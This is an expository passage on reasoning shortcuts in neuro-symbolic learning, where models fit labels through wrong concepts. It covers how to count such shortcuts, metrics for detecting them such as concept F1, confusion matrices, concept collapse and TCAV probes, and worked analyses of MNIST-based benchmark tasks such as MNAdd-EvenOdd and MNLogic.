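The two zeros don't rule out shortcuts in ordinary training, which doesn't impose the one-to-one requirement. MNIST-Half uses only the digits 0 to 4 and trains on the sums 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. A network can read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get every sum right. The one-to-one requirement excludes both shortcuts because each gives two digits the same reading. The car that reports pedestrians as red lights also merges two concepts. The number of shortcuts depends on the permitted outputs too, and MNIST-Half has five instead of two if the network can output any digit from 0 to 9.

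For the four tasks without handwritten digits, Takemura and colleagues wrote two to eight symbolic examples per task instead of using the real training sets, and they cut Kandinsky from 18 concepts to 8. Adding examples can only exclude more maps, so for CLE4EVR and the two driving tasks, any larger training set that contains these examples allows at most as many shortcuts as the examples alone. But where the solver hit the cap, we know only that the examples allow at least 10,000. The table therefore doesn't show that the full BDD-OIA or SDD-OIA training data allow 10,000 shortcuts, or any other particular number.

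The repair results are also weaker than a success rate of six tasks out of eight suggests. For BDD-OIA and Kandinsky, greedy repair fixed all 21 and all 8 concepts, respectively, which is the same as annotating everything. The failures on SDD-OIA and CLE4EVR are puzzling. Each round fixes a concept that was still free, so the procedure should finish after at most 21 and 8 constraints, respectively, and the authors allowed 100 rounds. They describe the failure on SDD-OIA as consistent with the NP-hardness of minimal repair, but that hardness applies to finding the smallest repair, and greedy repair only has to find one that works. Choosing concepts at random did repair CLE4EVR in 80% of runs, with about seven constraints on average. I suspect a problem in the encoding or the implementation, so I wouldn't use these failures as evidence that the tasks can't be repaired.

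### From possible shortcuts to likely ones

Counting shows the designer which maps fit the training labels, but not how often training ends at each one. As the 2026 overview points out, a model can still learn the intended concepts when the rules allow others. A count of 24 would imply a 1 in 24 chance of getting the concepts right only if training were equally likely to reach every map, which the counting theorem does not establish.

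The count of 24 includes only networks that commit to one reading of each combination, so it is not the total number of distinct solutions. Marconato and colleagues showed in 2023 that, for methods based on probabilistic logic, mixtures of fitting maps also fit the labels, so two fitting maps can produce infinitely many others. DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss can't represent all of these mixtures. If the intended map is the only one that fits, there is nothing to mix it with, so a count that finds no shortcuts is much more informative than a large one.

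A 2024 rsbench experiment gives a rough idea of how such a count relates to what trained models learn. Bortolotti and colleagues trained models on four-bit XOR with a separate network for each bit. Eight maps fit the labels: one flips no bits, six flip two and one flips all four. If training picked among them at random, models would get half the bits right on average, since each bit is flipped in four of the eight maps. DeepProbLog got 99% of the labels and 51% of the bits right, averaged over five runs. The researchers take such results as a sign that the models have no inherent preference between the intended map and the shortcuts.

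A run that had learned the intended map would have scored 100% on concepts, and one that had flipped every bit would have scored 0%. The reported spread was only 6 percentage points, so probably all five runs flipped two bits. If each run picked one of the eight maps at random, this would happen about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), so five runs are too few to tell whether training favours some maps over others. Any newer network with this architecture would have the same eight maps, but its chances of learning each one could differ.

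The number of shortcuts is also a poor measure of the harm a shortcut can do. The five shortcuts for AND in the limited network only reorder the bits, so they wouldn't affect any rule that treats the bits alike. The same kind of count for the car gives only one shortcut, the swap, which makes an ambulance drive at pedestrians.

Counting also assumes unlimited training data. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, study "shortcut risk", which accounts for the amount of data. According to the summary by Takemura and colleagues, this risk depends on the complexity of the rules, the number of training examples and the set of functions the network can learn. The count already depends on the rules and the set of functions, but more examples don't change it once every combination in the support has appeared.

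Yang and colleagues also prove that abductive learning can lower the risk compared with standard neuro-symbolic training. In abductive learning, the system corrects the network's reading to a nearby one that fits the label and trains the network on the correction. Suppose the label is 9 and the network reads 4 and 6. Changing one digit could give 4+5 or 3+6, so the correction depends on how the system measures distance. The risk falls only if this distance function is suitably chosen. The same maps fit the labels whichever function is used, but the choice can affect which of them the network moves towards.

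### When the model also learns its rules

All the counts so far give the model the correct rules. A concept bottleneck model has to learn the step from concepts to label as well, so a wrong rule can make up for wrong concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) call this a joint reasoning shortcut in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. The designer now has to count pairs, each made up of a concept map α and a learned rule β̂, that satisfy

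β̂(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training support.

When the label is Y = 2C₁ + C₂, a model that is given this rule has no shortcuts. A model that must also learn the rule can assign any four distinct two-bit codes to the four combinations of C₁ and C₂ and learn which label belongs to each code. There are 4! = 24 such assignments, and all of them get every label right.

In eight of the 24, including the intended one, each reported bit carries exactly one true bit, possibly flipped or in the other position, and a person inspecting the model could correct any flip or swap by renaming the outputs. In the other 16, at least one reported bit mixes the two true bits. For example, the model might report 10 as 11 and 11 as 10 but leave 00 and 01 alone. Its second bit is then 1 exactly when the two true bits differ.

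According to Takemura and colleagues' summary of the 2025 paper, removing every joint shortcut in which the model uses a single reading also removes those in which it splits its probability between readings, and the model's concepts are then identifiable. In the 2026 overview, this kind of result carries the same condition on split probabilities as results for known rules. In the two-bit example, more labeled images can't remove the shortcuts, because the training data already contains all four combinations and the 24 pairs give the same label for each. Annotating the concepts in one image of each combination would be enough, since that fixes the concept map and the labels then determine the rule.

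## Measuring whether a trained model has taken a shortcut

A count made before training shows how many wrong concept maps would fit the labels. To find out which map a trained model has learned, researchers compare its concepts with the true ones on test images. They look at the label score, the concept score, the concept confusion matrix and concept collapse, then test the model under conditions absent from training. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), a paper on preventing reasoning shortcuts, still used the first four measures.

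The table applies all five to an invented task. Each network reads single images of the digits 3, 4 and 5, and the rule labels each image by whether its digit is greater than 3. The test has 100 images of each digit. The first network has the intended concepts, the second swaps 4 and 5, and the third reads both as 4.

| | Intended | Swap | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of 3, read as 3 / 4 / 5 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
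| Images of 4, read as 3 / 4 / 5 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Images of 5, read as 3 / 4 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Label accuracy, "greater than 3?" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Concept accuracy | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| Concept F1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Concept collapse | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Label accuracy under a new rule, "is it a 5?" | 100% | 33% | 67% |

### Label score and concept score

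Wrong concepts only count as a reasoning shortcut if the model fits the labels, so a test has to check the label score first, even though that score can't reveal a shortcut. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues therefore trained models from different random seeds until they had 30 per method that gave the correct labels a likelihood of at least 0.95, then counted how many of these had learned wrong concepts. On digit addition with every pair in the training set, the share with wrong concepts was 97% for DeepProbLog, 83% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. It fell to zero for all three when the network had to process each digit separately.

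Papers usually report performance on both labels and concepts as F1 scores. For one value, such as the digit 4, precision is the share of the model's predictions of 4 that are correct, and recall is the share of real 4s that the model identifies. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all values, so a rare value counts as much as a common one. The merging network has an F1 of 1 for the digit 3, 0.67 for 4 (precision 0.5, recall 1) and 0 for 5, so its macro F1 is 0.56.

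A driving scene has many yes/no concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues compute an F1 score for each of the 21 concepts and average the scores. They do the same for the four actions that serve as labels. A model that never reports pedestrians gets zero for that concept, even if pedestrians are rare in the test.

That zero lowers the average by at most 1/21, or about 0.05, so a model that never detects pedestrians correctly can still have a good average. Similarly, in the 2023 experiments, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks had concept F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.78 on a multiplication task, although both got one of the digits wrong every time.

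Marconato and colleagues suggested that, for a handwritten-digit task, a concept score below roughly 0.95 points to a shortcut. This threshold doesn't carry over to real dashcam images, where a network trained directly on concept annotations reached only 0.60 and DeepProbLog trained on labels alone reached 0.39. A shortcut could explain the gap between these two scores, but the rest of the shortfall must have other causes, such as hard images or poor annotations. A test on realistic images therefore needs a reference network trained directly on concept annotations.

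### What the confusion matrix adds

A confusion matrix has a row for each true value and a column for each value the model reports. The first three rows of the table above contain a confusion matrix for each network. These matrices distinguish the swap from the merger, which matters because renaming the outputs can repair a swap but not a merger. The merger nevertheless has a much higher F1 score than the swap.

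A model that has taken a shortcut typically assigns nearly all images of one value to the same wrong value, while a model with weak perception scatters its errors. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) used confusion matrices, which make these patterns visible, to show that DeepProbLog had learned the wrong bits for three-bit parity despite high label accuracy.

Scattered errors can also come from a shortcut. A network that processes a whole image might read the pair 4 and 3 as 5 and 2, and the pair 4 and 6 as 2 and 8. Both sums stay correct, but the row for 4 now has entries under 5 and 2, which looks like a failure to recognize the digit. Giving each combination of concepts its own row and column avoids the problem. Marconato and colleagues did this for the driving task and found that DeepProbLog sometimes reported the same combination for every scene that calls for a particular action.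 With 21 yes/no concepts there are about 2.1 million possible combinations, so the matrix can only cover those that appear in the test.

### Concept collapse

Concept collapse condenses one aspect of the matrix into a number:

collapse = 1 − p/m

Collapse is 1 − p/m, where p is the number of concept values that the model uses at least once and m is the number available. Bortolotti and colleagues report a collapse of 0.61 for DeepProbLog on an addition task whose training set contains only pairs of even digits and pairs of odd digits. With ten digits available, 1 − p/10 = 0.61 gives p = 3.9, so the model used about four of them. This p is not a whole number because 0.61 is an average over ten runs.

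A model with low collapse can still have learned the wrong concepts. The swapping network has a collapse of zero because it uses all three digits, even though it uses two of them wrongly. On four-bit parity, DeepProbLog had a collapse of 0.01 but got only about half the bits right. High collapse doesn't prove that a model has taken a shortcut either, since an untrained network that answers "4" to every image would score 0.9 on ten digits.

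The formula is also sensitive to noise, because it counts a value as used even if the model outputs it only once. If the merging network classified just one of its 100 images of 5 correctly, its collapse would drop from 0.33 to 0. Ignoring values that the model outputs for fewer than, say, 1% of images would make the measure more robust.

For driving, Bortolotti and colleagues treat each combination of the 21 concepts as one value, and m is the number of distinct combinations that occur in either the annotations or the predictions. Suppose a test contains 100 true combinations and a model predicts 100 others instead. Then m is 200, p is 100 and the collapse is 0.5, even if the model hasn't merged any combinations. If it predicted 300 others, the collapse would fall to 0.25. A more erratic model can therefore appear less collapsed, and collapse values for driving aren't comparable with those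 for digits.

### Testing the concepts under a new rule

The ambulance test changes the rule but keeps the concepts. If the tester also keeps the images, perception is as hard as before, so a neuro-symbolic model's lower label score must come from its concepts. A good score is evidence only about the concepts the new rule depends on. For example, all three invented networks would still score 100% on the question "is it a 3?". If the test also uses new images or combinations, the tester has to score the concepts on these too, because the model may fail to recognise them.

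Concept bottleneck models and plain networks have the old rule in their weights, so they can fail under a new rule they never learned even if their concepts are perfect. A fairer test would retrain only the last layer on the new rule. Without a step like this, a plain network's larger drop in performance is not evidence that its concepts are worse than DeepProbLog's.

### Networks that do not report their concepts

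Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, the technique that researchers use to look for concepts inside plain networks. It works as follows:

1. The user collects images that show the concept, such as striped textures, and random images for comparison.
2. The network processes both sets, and the user records the activations in one layer.
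3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each image of a class such as "zebra", the user computes S = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the zebra output with respect to the layer's activations. If S is positive, a small push towards "striped" raises the zebra output.
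5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S is positive.

Even a meaningless set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

Bortolotti and colleagues adapt the method to fill in a confusion matrix, using the sign of S on an image to judge whether the concept is present. But S measures whether more of the concept would raise the output. On a road with no pedestrians, a push towards "pedestrian" could well raise the output for "stop". The choice of layer can make this worse. The team typically probes the second-to-last layer, and if only a linear layer lies between it and a class's raw score, the gradient is the same for every image, so the sign of S for that class can't depend on what is in the picture.

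They warn that TCAV can misjudge what a network has learned, even when the linear classifier does well on held-out images, because a concept may not be linearly separable in the layer. According to their appendix, this can lead to overestimating collapse and underestimating concept quality. Their main text attributes the low collapse of plain networks partly to TCAV noise, which is an error in the opposite direction. Both errors can occur, since a probe that always gives the same answer raises measured collapse and an erratic one lowers it. This makes collapse figures obtained through TCAV hard to interpret.

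Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, confirm that a probe's accuracy is a poor guarantee that it detects the intended concept. They trained probes for 148 concepts on ResNet50, a standard image network. For each concept, such as "horse", they collected images without horses that the probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe to detect those images. These second probes saw no examples of their concepts in training, yet they detected the concepts with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Much of an ordinary probe's success may therefore come from things that accompany the concept, such as fields and fences. The researchers recommend checking whether a probe responds to the part of the image that contains the concept. Probes designed to take account of location, and to find a concept wherever it appears,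 did better on such checks.

Two other papers deal with TCAV's instability. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that different random images give different scores for the same network and concept, and that adding more random images doesn't always fix this. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace the problem to step 5, which counts only whether S is above zero, so a tiny change can determine whether an image is counted. They replace the count with a smooth function, which makes the score steadier, but it can still reflect the wrong concept.

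*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem most directly. Its method divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the candidate concepts and the label at once, and reports how much none of them explains. When two concepts overlap, the stronger contributor gets the shared part. On simulated images with known answers, its error in the layer before the output was 0.22, on a scale from 0 (exact) to 1, against 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. The researchers also audited a skin-cancer network using images with a microscope artefact that was absent from its training data. A linear probe gave the artefact up to 12% of the total importance, while ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers. However, ICON produces a share for each layer rather than a reading for each image, so it can't fill in a confusion matrix. It is better suited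 to checking whether a concept found by a probe matters to the network at all.

### Annotations and repeated runs

Measuring concepts requires concept annotations for the test images, even though training can be done without them. Generated tasks come with these annotations because the program sets the concepts before it draws the image, but people have to annotate real photographs. About 100 annotated images per value are enough to estimate each entry in a row of the confusion matrix to within 10 percentage points, and far fewer are enough to detect a complete swap. Training probes requires additional annotated images.

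The annotations can be wrong. In the real driving data, they mark the concepts needed for a left turn as absent in many scenes. Marconato and colleagues found that models trained on these annotations also predicted that the concepts were absent.

If nobody has annotated the concepts, one can train several models to a high label score and compare the concepts they assign to the same images. Where they disagree, at least one is wrong. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses this idea to define a combination of concepts as affected by shortcuts if two maps that fit the labels assign it different concepts. The three invented networks agree on every 3 and disagree about the 4s and 5s. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the models may have taken the same shortcut.

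Repeated runs are necessary even with full annotations. Bortolotti and colleagues averaged their main results over ten random seeds and some others over five. Five runs are enough to show that a shortcut is common, but too few to show that a remedy works. If a model learns a shortcut in one run out of five on average, a set of five runs will miss it 33% of the time, and a set of ten will miss it 11% of the time. Thirty runs will almost certainly catch it, but thirty clean runs are still compatible with a shortcut rate of nearly 10%.

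The average over runs can also mislead. If five runs learn the intended digits and five learn the swap, mean concept accuracy is 67%, the same as if all ten had learned the merger. Averaging their confusion matrices would suggest a network that guesses between 4 and 5, though none of the ten does. The standard deviation reveals the problem in this case, but not in every case. Suppose half the runs classify both digits as 4 and the other half classify both as 5. Every run has 67% concept accuracy, so the standard deviation is zero, yet under the rule "is it a 5?" half the runs miss every 5 and the other half mistake every 4 for a 5. Researchers should publish the matrices run by run, or at least group the runs by the map they learned.

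### Reading the scores together

In the table below, a "low" concept score means low compared with the same network trained on concept annotations. The scores can be ambiguous. In rsbench's rendered driving scenes, networks using CLIP features scored 0.90 on labels, 0.43 on concepts and 0.81 on labels under the ambulance rule, so either the probe was bad or the new rule failed to expose a shortcut. An example of the last row comes from Bortolotti and colleagues' task with drawn shapes, where a concept bottleneck model had the best concept score of the five models compared, 0.59, but scored only 0.36 on labels. They attribute the low label score to a final linear layer too simple for the rule.

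| Labels | Concepts | Labels under a new rule | Likeliest explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Intended concepts, as far as the new rule depends on them | Scores of individual concepts |
| High | Low | Low | Reasoning shortcut | Each run's confusion matrix, for swaps and mergers |
| High | Low, reported by the model | High | Shortcut that the new rule does not expose | A rule on which the learned and intended maps differ |
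| High | Low, read by a probe | High | Badly chosen probe, or an unexposed shortcut | Another layer or probe, and where in the image it responds |
| High | High | Low | Old rule still in the weights, or unfamiliar images | A retrained last layer, and concept scores on the new images |
| Low | Low | Low | Weak perception or too little training | Longer training, and whether the reference network also struggles |
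| Low | High | Low | Final layer unable to compute the rule | The same concepts with the stated rule in place of that layer |

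## Arithmetic tests built from handwritten digits

Several tasks for studying reasoning shortcuts require a model to do arithmetic on images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Networks trained with labels learn to read these digits almost perfectly, so when a model misreads them in one of these tasks, it is rarely because the images are hard to read.

### MNIST-Addition

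*DeepProbLog: Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2018) introduced MNIST-Addition. A model receives images of two handwritten digits side by side, and the training loss depends only on its predicted sum. There are 100 ordered pairs of digits and, as *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) points out, 19 possible sums.

A network that takes in both digits as one image can read 3+5 as 4+4 or 1+7 and still get the sum right. Only 0+0 and 9+9 have a sum that no other pair shares. With all 100 pairs in training, the counting formula for unrestricted networks gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps that get every sum right. No pairs are then left to hold out for testing, but changing the task can expose these shortcuts. If the task becomes multiplication, for example, a network that reads 3 and 5 as 4 and 4 gives 16 instead of 15.

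If the same network reads each digit separately, none of these shortcuts is possible, because doubles such as 5+5=10 determine the value of every digit. Using two different networks, one for each position, also leaves no shortcut. The sums would stay correct if the left network read every digit too high by some amount and the right network read every digit too low by the same amount, but the left network would then have to read 9 as 10 or more, which is not a digit. This agrees with the 2023 experiments, in which processing the digits separately reduced the share of models with wrong digits to zero.

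When a network reads each digit separately, a designer who wants shortcuts has to leave out some pairs of digits, but that isn't always enough. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* splits MNIST-Addition into nine tasks, learned one after another, each with only two consecutive sums. One task has the sums 6 and 7. If every pair with those sums appears, 3+3=6 fixes the reading of 3, then 3+4=7 fixes 4, 2+4=6 fixes 2, 2+5=7 fixes 5, and so on until the network has to read every digit from 0 to 7 correctly. To create a shortcut, the designer has to leave out pairs that break this chain.

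### MNAdd-Half

MNAdd-Half, called MNIST-Half in the solver experiments, uses the digits 0 to 4 and trains on the sums 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. The first two sums fix the values of 0 and 1, but the other two leave 2, 3 and 4 ambiguous. The *rsbench* website lists 2,940 training images, 840 for validation, 420 for testing on the same pairs and 1,080 for testing on the others. Counting both orders, there are seven training pairs and 18 held-out ones, so there are 60 test images per pair.

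Suppose one network reads each digit separately. The sum 0+0=0 forces it to read 0 correctly, and 0+1=1 then forces it to read 1 correctly. No sum combines either digit with 2, 3 or 4. If the network reads 2 as 2+d, the remaining sums force it to read 3 as 3−d and 4 as 4−d. When its outputs are limited to the digits 0 to 4, d can be 0, 1 or 2.

| Reading of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2+3 (training) | 2+4 (training) | 2+2 (held out) | 3+4 (held out) |
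|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 0, 1, 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | **6** | **5** |
| 0, 1, 4, 1, 2 | 5 | 6 | **8** | **3** |

The *rsbench* website lists these three solutions. However, its summary table gives each digit ten possible values, so d can range from −2 to 3 and there are five shortcuts instead of two.

A model should get the same scores whichever shortcut it learns, and it should read only the 0s and 1s correctly. On the training pairs, 6 of every 14 digits are a 0 or a 1, so its digit accuracy should be 43%. On the held-out pairs, its digit accuracy should be 39%, and the only sum it should get right is 1+1, for a label accuracy of 6%.

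*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports results to compare with these predictions, from five training runs each of DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on MNAdd-Half. All three methods reached at least 90% label accuracy on the training pairs but classified only about 43% of the digits correctly. On held-out pairs, label accuracy was barely above zero and digit accuracy was about 40%. Every run probably took a shortcut, because even one run that learned the intended digits would have raised its method's average digit accuracy on the training pairs to about 54%.

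The models were almost certain of their sums on held-out pairs, although nearly all of those sums were wrong. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 92 to 95 percentage points on these pairs, compared with one or two points on the training pairs.

The paper describes 0 as the only digit whose meaning the training data determine, while the website also includes 1. The website is correct if the network reads each digit separately, because a network that reads 0 correctly can only get 0+1=1 right by reading 1 as 1.

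### MNAdd-EvenOdd

MNAdd-EvenOdd uses all ten digits, but each training pair is either all even or all odd. There are eight pairs:

- Even: 0+6=6, 2+8=10, 4+6=10, 4+8=12
- Odd: 1+5=6, 3+7=10, 1+9=10, 3+9=12

Counting both orders, these are 16 of the 100 possible pairs. The other 84 form the out-of-distribution test and include every pair that mixes an even digit with an odd one. According to the *rsbench* website, there are 6,720 training images, 1,920 validation images, 960 test images of pairs seen in training and 5,040 test images of held-out pairs.

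If a network assigns each digit a value separately, the training pairs of even digits leave one number, u, undetermined. If the network assigns 0 the value u, it has to assign 6 the value 6−u. Then 4+6=10 requires a value of 4+u for 4, 4+8=12 requires 8−u for 8, and 2+8=10 requires 2+u for 2. So the values of 0, 2 and 4 shift up by u, and those of 6 and 8 shift down by u. The pairs of odd digits leave a separate number, v, undetermined. The values of 1 and 3 shift up by v, and those of 5, 7 and 9 shift down by v. Every training pair contains one digit that shifts up and one that shifts down by the same amount, so its sum stays the same.

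Since the network can only output 0 to 9, u and v can each be any whole number from 0 to 5. That gives 6 × 6 = 36 readings, of which 35 are shortcuts. The website lists 49 shortcuts, which it says come from finding integer solutions to the system. The most likely explanation is that this count requires readings to be non-negative but doesn't cap them at 9. Then u can also be 6, which turns 4 into 10, and v can also be −1, which turns 9 into 10. This gives 7 × 7 = 49 solutions. Of these, 13 use a "digit" 10, and one of the remaining 36 is the intended reading. The solver in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* also found 35 shortcuts, only one of which was one-to-one.

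That one-to-one shortcut has u = v = 5. It adds five to every digit from 0 to 4 and subtracts five from every digit from 5 to 9, so even digits become odd and odd digits become even. The table compares it with the intended reading and three other shortcuts.

| Reading of 0 to 9, in order | u, v | Different digits used | Digits read correctly | Held-out sums correct, of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 | 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 84 |
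| 0 6 2 8 4 0 6 2 8 4 | 0, 5 | 5 | 5 | 21 |
| 5 5 7 7 9 1 1 3 3 5 | 5, 4 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 3 5 5 7 3 3 5 5 7 | 3, 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 6 7 8 9 0 1 2 3 4 | 5, 5 | 10 | 0 | 34 |

The third row is the website's own example of a shortcut. The last row shows why accuracy on held-out sums is a poor substitute for checking the digits. The network in that row misreads every digit but still gets 40% of the held-out sums right, because its errors cancel whenever one digit is below 5 and the other is not. It gets more of these sums right than the network in the second row, which reads half the digits correctly.

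The held-out pairs 0+8, 2+6, 1+7 and 3+5 can't expose any of the 35 shortcuts, because one digit moves up and the other moves down by the same amount, so every reading gives the correct sum. Adding the pair 0+1 to the training set would remove every shortcut, because it requires u + v to be zero.

### What models have learned on MNAdd-EvenOdd

In the first version of *A Benchmark Suite for Systematically Evaluating Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), Bortolotti and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks, a concept bottleneck model, a plain network and a network using CLIP features on MNAdd-EvenOdd. The training pairs have only three different sums, and half of the pairs add up to 10, so a model that always answered "10" would be right half the time. DeepProbLog did much better than that, with an F1 score of 0.94 on the sums, but it scored only 0.06 on the digits.

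The equations predict this low digit score for a model that fits the labels without learning the intended digits. A network that gets u wrong misreads all five even digits, and one that gets v wrong misreads all five odd digits. In 25 of the 36 readings, both values are wrong, so the network misreads every digit.

The collapse score shows that DeepProbLog used about four of the ten digits on average over ten runs. Every reading maps all the even digits to values of the same parity, and does the same with the odd digits. If the two groups end up with different parities, the network uses at least six digits, and if they share one, it uses three to five. An average near four therefore means that at least seven of the ten runs mapped both groups to the same parity, as the third and fourth rows of the table do. If each run had picked one of the 36 readings at random, the average would have been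 6.2. Training apparently favoured readings that merge digits, even though Bortolotti and colleagues had added a term to the loss that rewards a model for using all ten.

That calculation assumes the network reads each digit separately. Bortolotti and colleagues write that it does, but their description of the architecture lists an input of 28 by 56 pixels, the size of both digits together. A network with that input could read the 16 training pairs in 63⁸ ways, or about 250 trillion. It could also collapse further, such as by reading every pair as 3+3, 5+5 or 6+6. Merging digits explains the low collapse-adjusted variety in either case, but the exact set of possible shortcuts depends on which description is correct.

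The out-of-distribution test needs care when the comparison includes models that must learn how to get from digits to their sum. A concept bottleneck model or a plain network is trained only on the sums 6, 10 and 12. Only seven of the 84 held-out pairs have one of those sums, so such a model can hardly score above 8%, even if it recognises every digit. The digit scores are therefore the fairer comparison with DeepProbLog, which has addition built in. The rsbench paper concludes from tests across the suite that learning good concepts is far from solved for both purely neural and neuro-symbolic models.

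In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), standard DeepProbLog still learned the shortcut on MNAdd-EvenOdd, with a digit F1 of only 4%. A modified version given one labeled example of each digit reached 96%. In principle, one labeled even digit and one labeled odd digit are enough to identify the correct reading, because they determine u and v. For the same reason, the count of 35 has little bearing on a vision-language model that learned to read digits before it saw the task. Such a model starts with the information missing from the sums, and fitting them does not require it to change its correct reading.

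### MNMath

MNMath extends addition to systems of equations. The designer chooses the number of digits and writes the equations in a configuration file, and the generator joins the digits into one image. The model gives one answer per equation. The designer also sets the sizes of the training, validation and test sets and can create further test sets with combinations that are absent from the training set.

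A model can solve a small system of equations even if it swaps two digits. In the *rsbench* website's example, a model confuses 3 with 4 and still solves the training system, but it answers 5 to a new problem, 2+4. A second equation can rule out the swap by giving the two digits different weights, as 2×3+4=10 did in the earlier example.

Bortolotti and colleagues also tested models on a task where the answer is true or false instead of a number. The model has to decide whether two equations hold. They claim that a model can solve this task by reading every digit as 4. But both equations hold when every digit is 4, so this model always answers "true" and is wrong whenever the actual digits don't satisfy both equations.

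According to the same paper, the generator produces equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If so, the reading fits only half of the training set and isn't a shortcut. It might get more than half of the individual answers right, because a negative example can violate only one of its two equations, but it can't get them all right. More generally, a network that gives every digit the same value always produces the same label, so it fits the training data only if every example has that label. The claim would be correct for a training set that contained only true equations, so designers have good reason to check the class balance before counting shortcuts.

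True-or-false labels allow less obvious shortcuts because they carry less information than sums. Under the rule a+b=c+d, for example, a network could read every digit k as 9−k, so that 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. Each side then becomes 18 minus its true value, so the two sides are equal exactly when the true sums are equal. The network would label every example correctly while misreading every digit. If the labels were sums, this misreading would give wrong answers, because 1+2 would become 8+7, which is 15 instead of 3.

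The collapse score also doesn't detect this kind of shortcut. In the 2024 MNMath results, DeepProbLog likewise had almost no collapse but read only 11% of the digits correctly. The low collapse rules out reading every digit as a 4, which would have a collapse of 0.9, but it doesn't identify what the model did learn. A random one-to-one mapping of the ten digits would get one digit right on average, for an accuracy of 10%, and a network that guessed at random for each image would also score about 10%. A confusion matrix would distinguish the two cases.

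## Logical tests built from random formulas and drawn shapes

Besides arithmetic tasks, the suite by Bortolotti and colleagues has three logical tasks with true-or-false labels. MNLogic uses handwritten bits, Kand-Logic uses drawn shapes, and CLE4EVR uses rendered three-dimensional scenes.

### MNLogic

An MNLogic input is a row of MNIST images of 0 and 1, which stand for false and true. The label is true if the bits satisfy a logical formula. By default the formula is XOR over all the bits, but the designer can write another one or have a script draw one at random. A random formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins some of the bits, some of them negated, with "or". The designer sets the number of bits, the number of clauses and the number of bits per clause.

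These settings determine how often the formula is true. A clause with three bits is false for one string in eight, so a random formula with five such clauses is true for about (7/8)⁵ = 51% of strings on average, and one with 20 clauses for about 7%. The generator alternates between true and false examples, with repetition, to keep the labels balanced. With 20 clauses, the few strings that make the formula true therefore repeat often.

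As a small example, take three bits and the formula

(c₁ or c₂) and (not c₂ or c₃).

If c₂ is false, the second clause holds, so the label equals c₁. If c₂ is true, the first clause holds, so the label equals c₃. The formula is therefore true for 100, 101, 011 and 111, and false for the other four strings.

Suppose training includes all eight strings and a separate network reads each bit. Only the intended map fits the labels, because flipping c₂ would make the label follow the wrong bit, and flipping c₁ or c₃ would make the label wrong whenever it followed that bit. If the model can also report the bits in a different order, there is one shortcut, which swaps the first and third bits and flips the second. For example, it reads 100 as 011, and both strings are true. If one network reads the whole row, 65,536 maps fit the labels, the same number as for three-bit XOR, because both formulas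 are true for four strings and false for four.

The generator rejects trivial clauses, such as "c₁ or not c₁", which is always true. But it checks each clause separately, so the full formula can still ignore a bit. In the earlier example "(c₁ or c₂) and (c₁ or not c₂)", neither clause is trivial, but c₂ has no effect on the label. A second check stops the program if all the sampled strings have the same label, which catches a formula that is always false but not one that ignores a bit. A designer can find ignored bits by flipping each bit in turn and checking whether the label changes for any string.

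The designer can also list which strings may appear in training and which may appear only in the out-of-distribution test. For a faster version of the task, the generator can replace each handwritten digit with a single black or white pixel.

### Why models got half the bits right on four-bit XOR

In the 2024 experiment on four-bit XOR mentioned earlier, DeepProbLog got 99% of the labels right but only 51% of the bits after training on 1,000 images. The table shows what the string 1000, whose label is "odd", becomes under each of the eight maps that fit the labels.

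| Positions flipped | Reading of 1000 | Ones in the reading | Bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1000 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 0100 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0010 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 0001 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1110 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 1101 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 1011 | 3 | 2 |
| All four | 0111 | 3 | 0 |

The number of ones stays odd in every row, so the label is always correct, but on average only two of the four bits are correct. A network that guessed each bit at random would also get 50% of the bits right, but it would get only about half the labels right, so DeepProbLog must have read the bits consistently.

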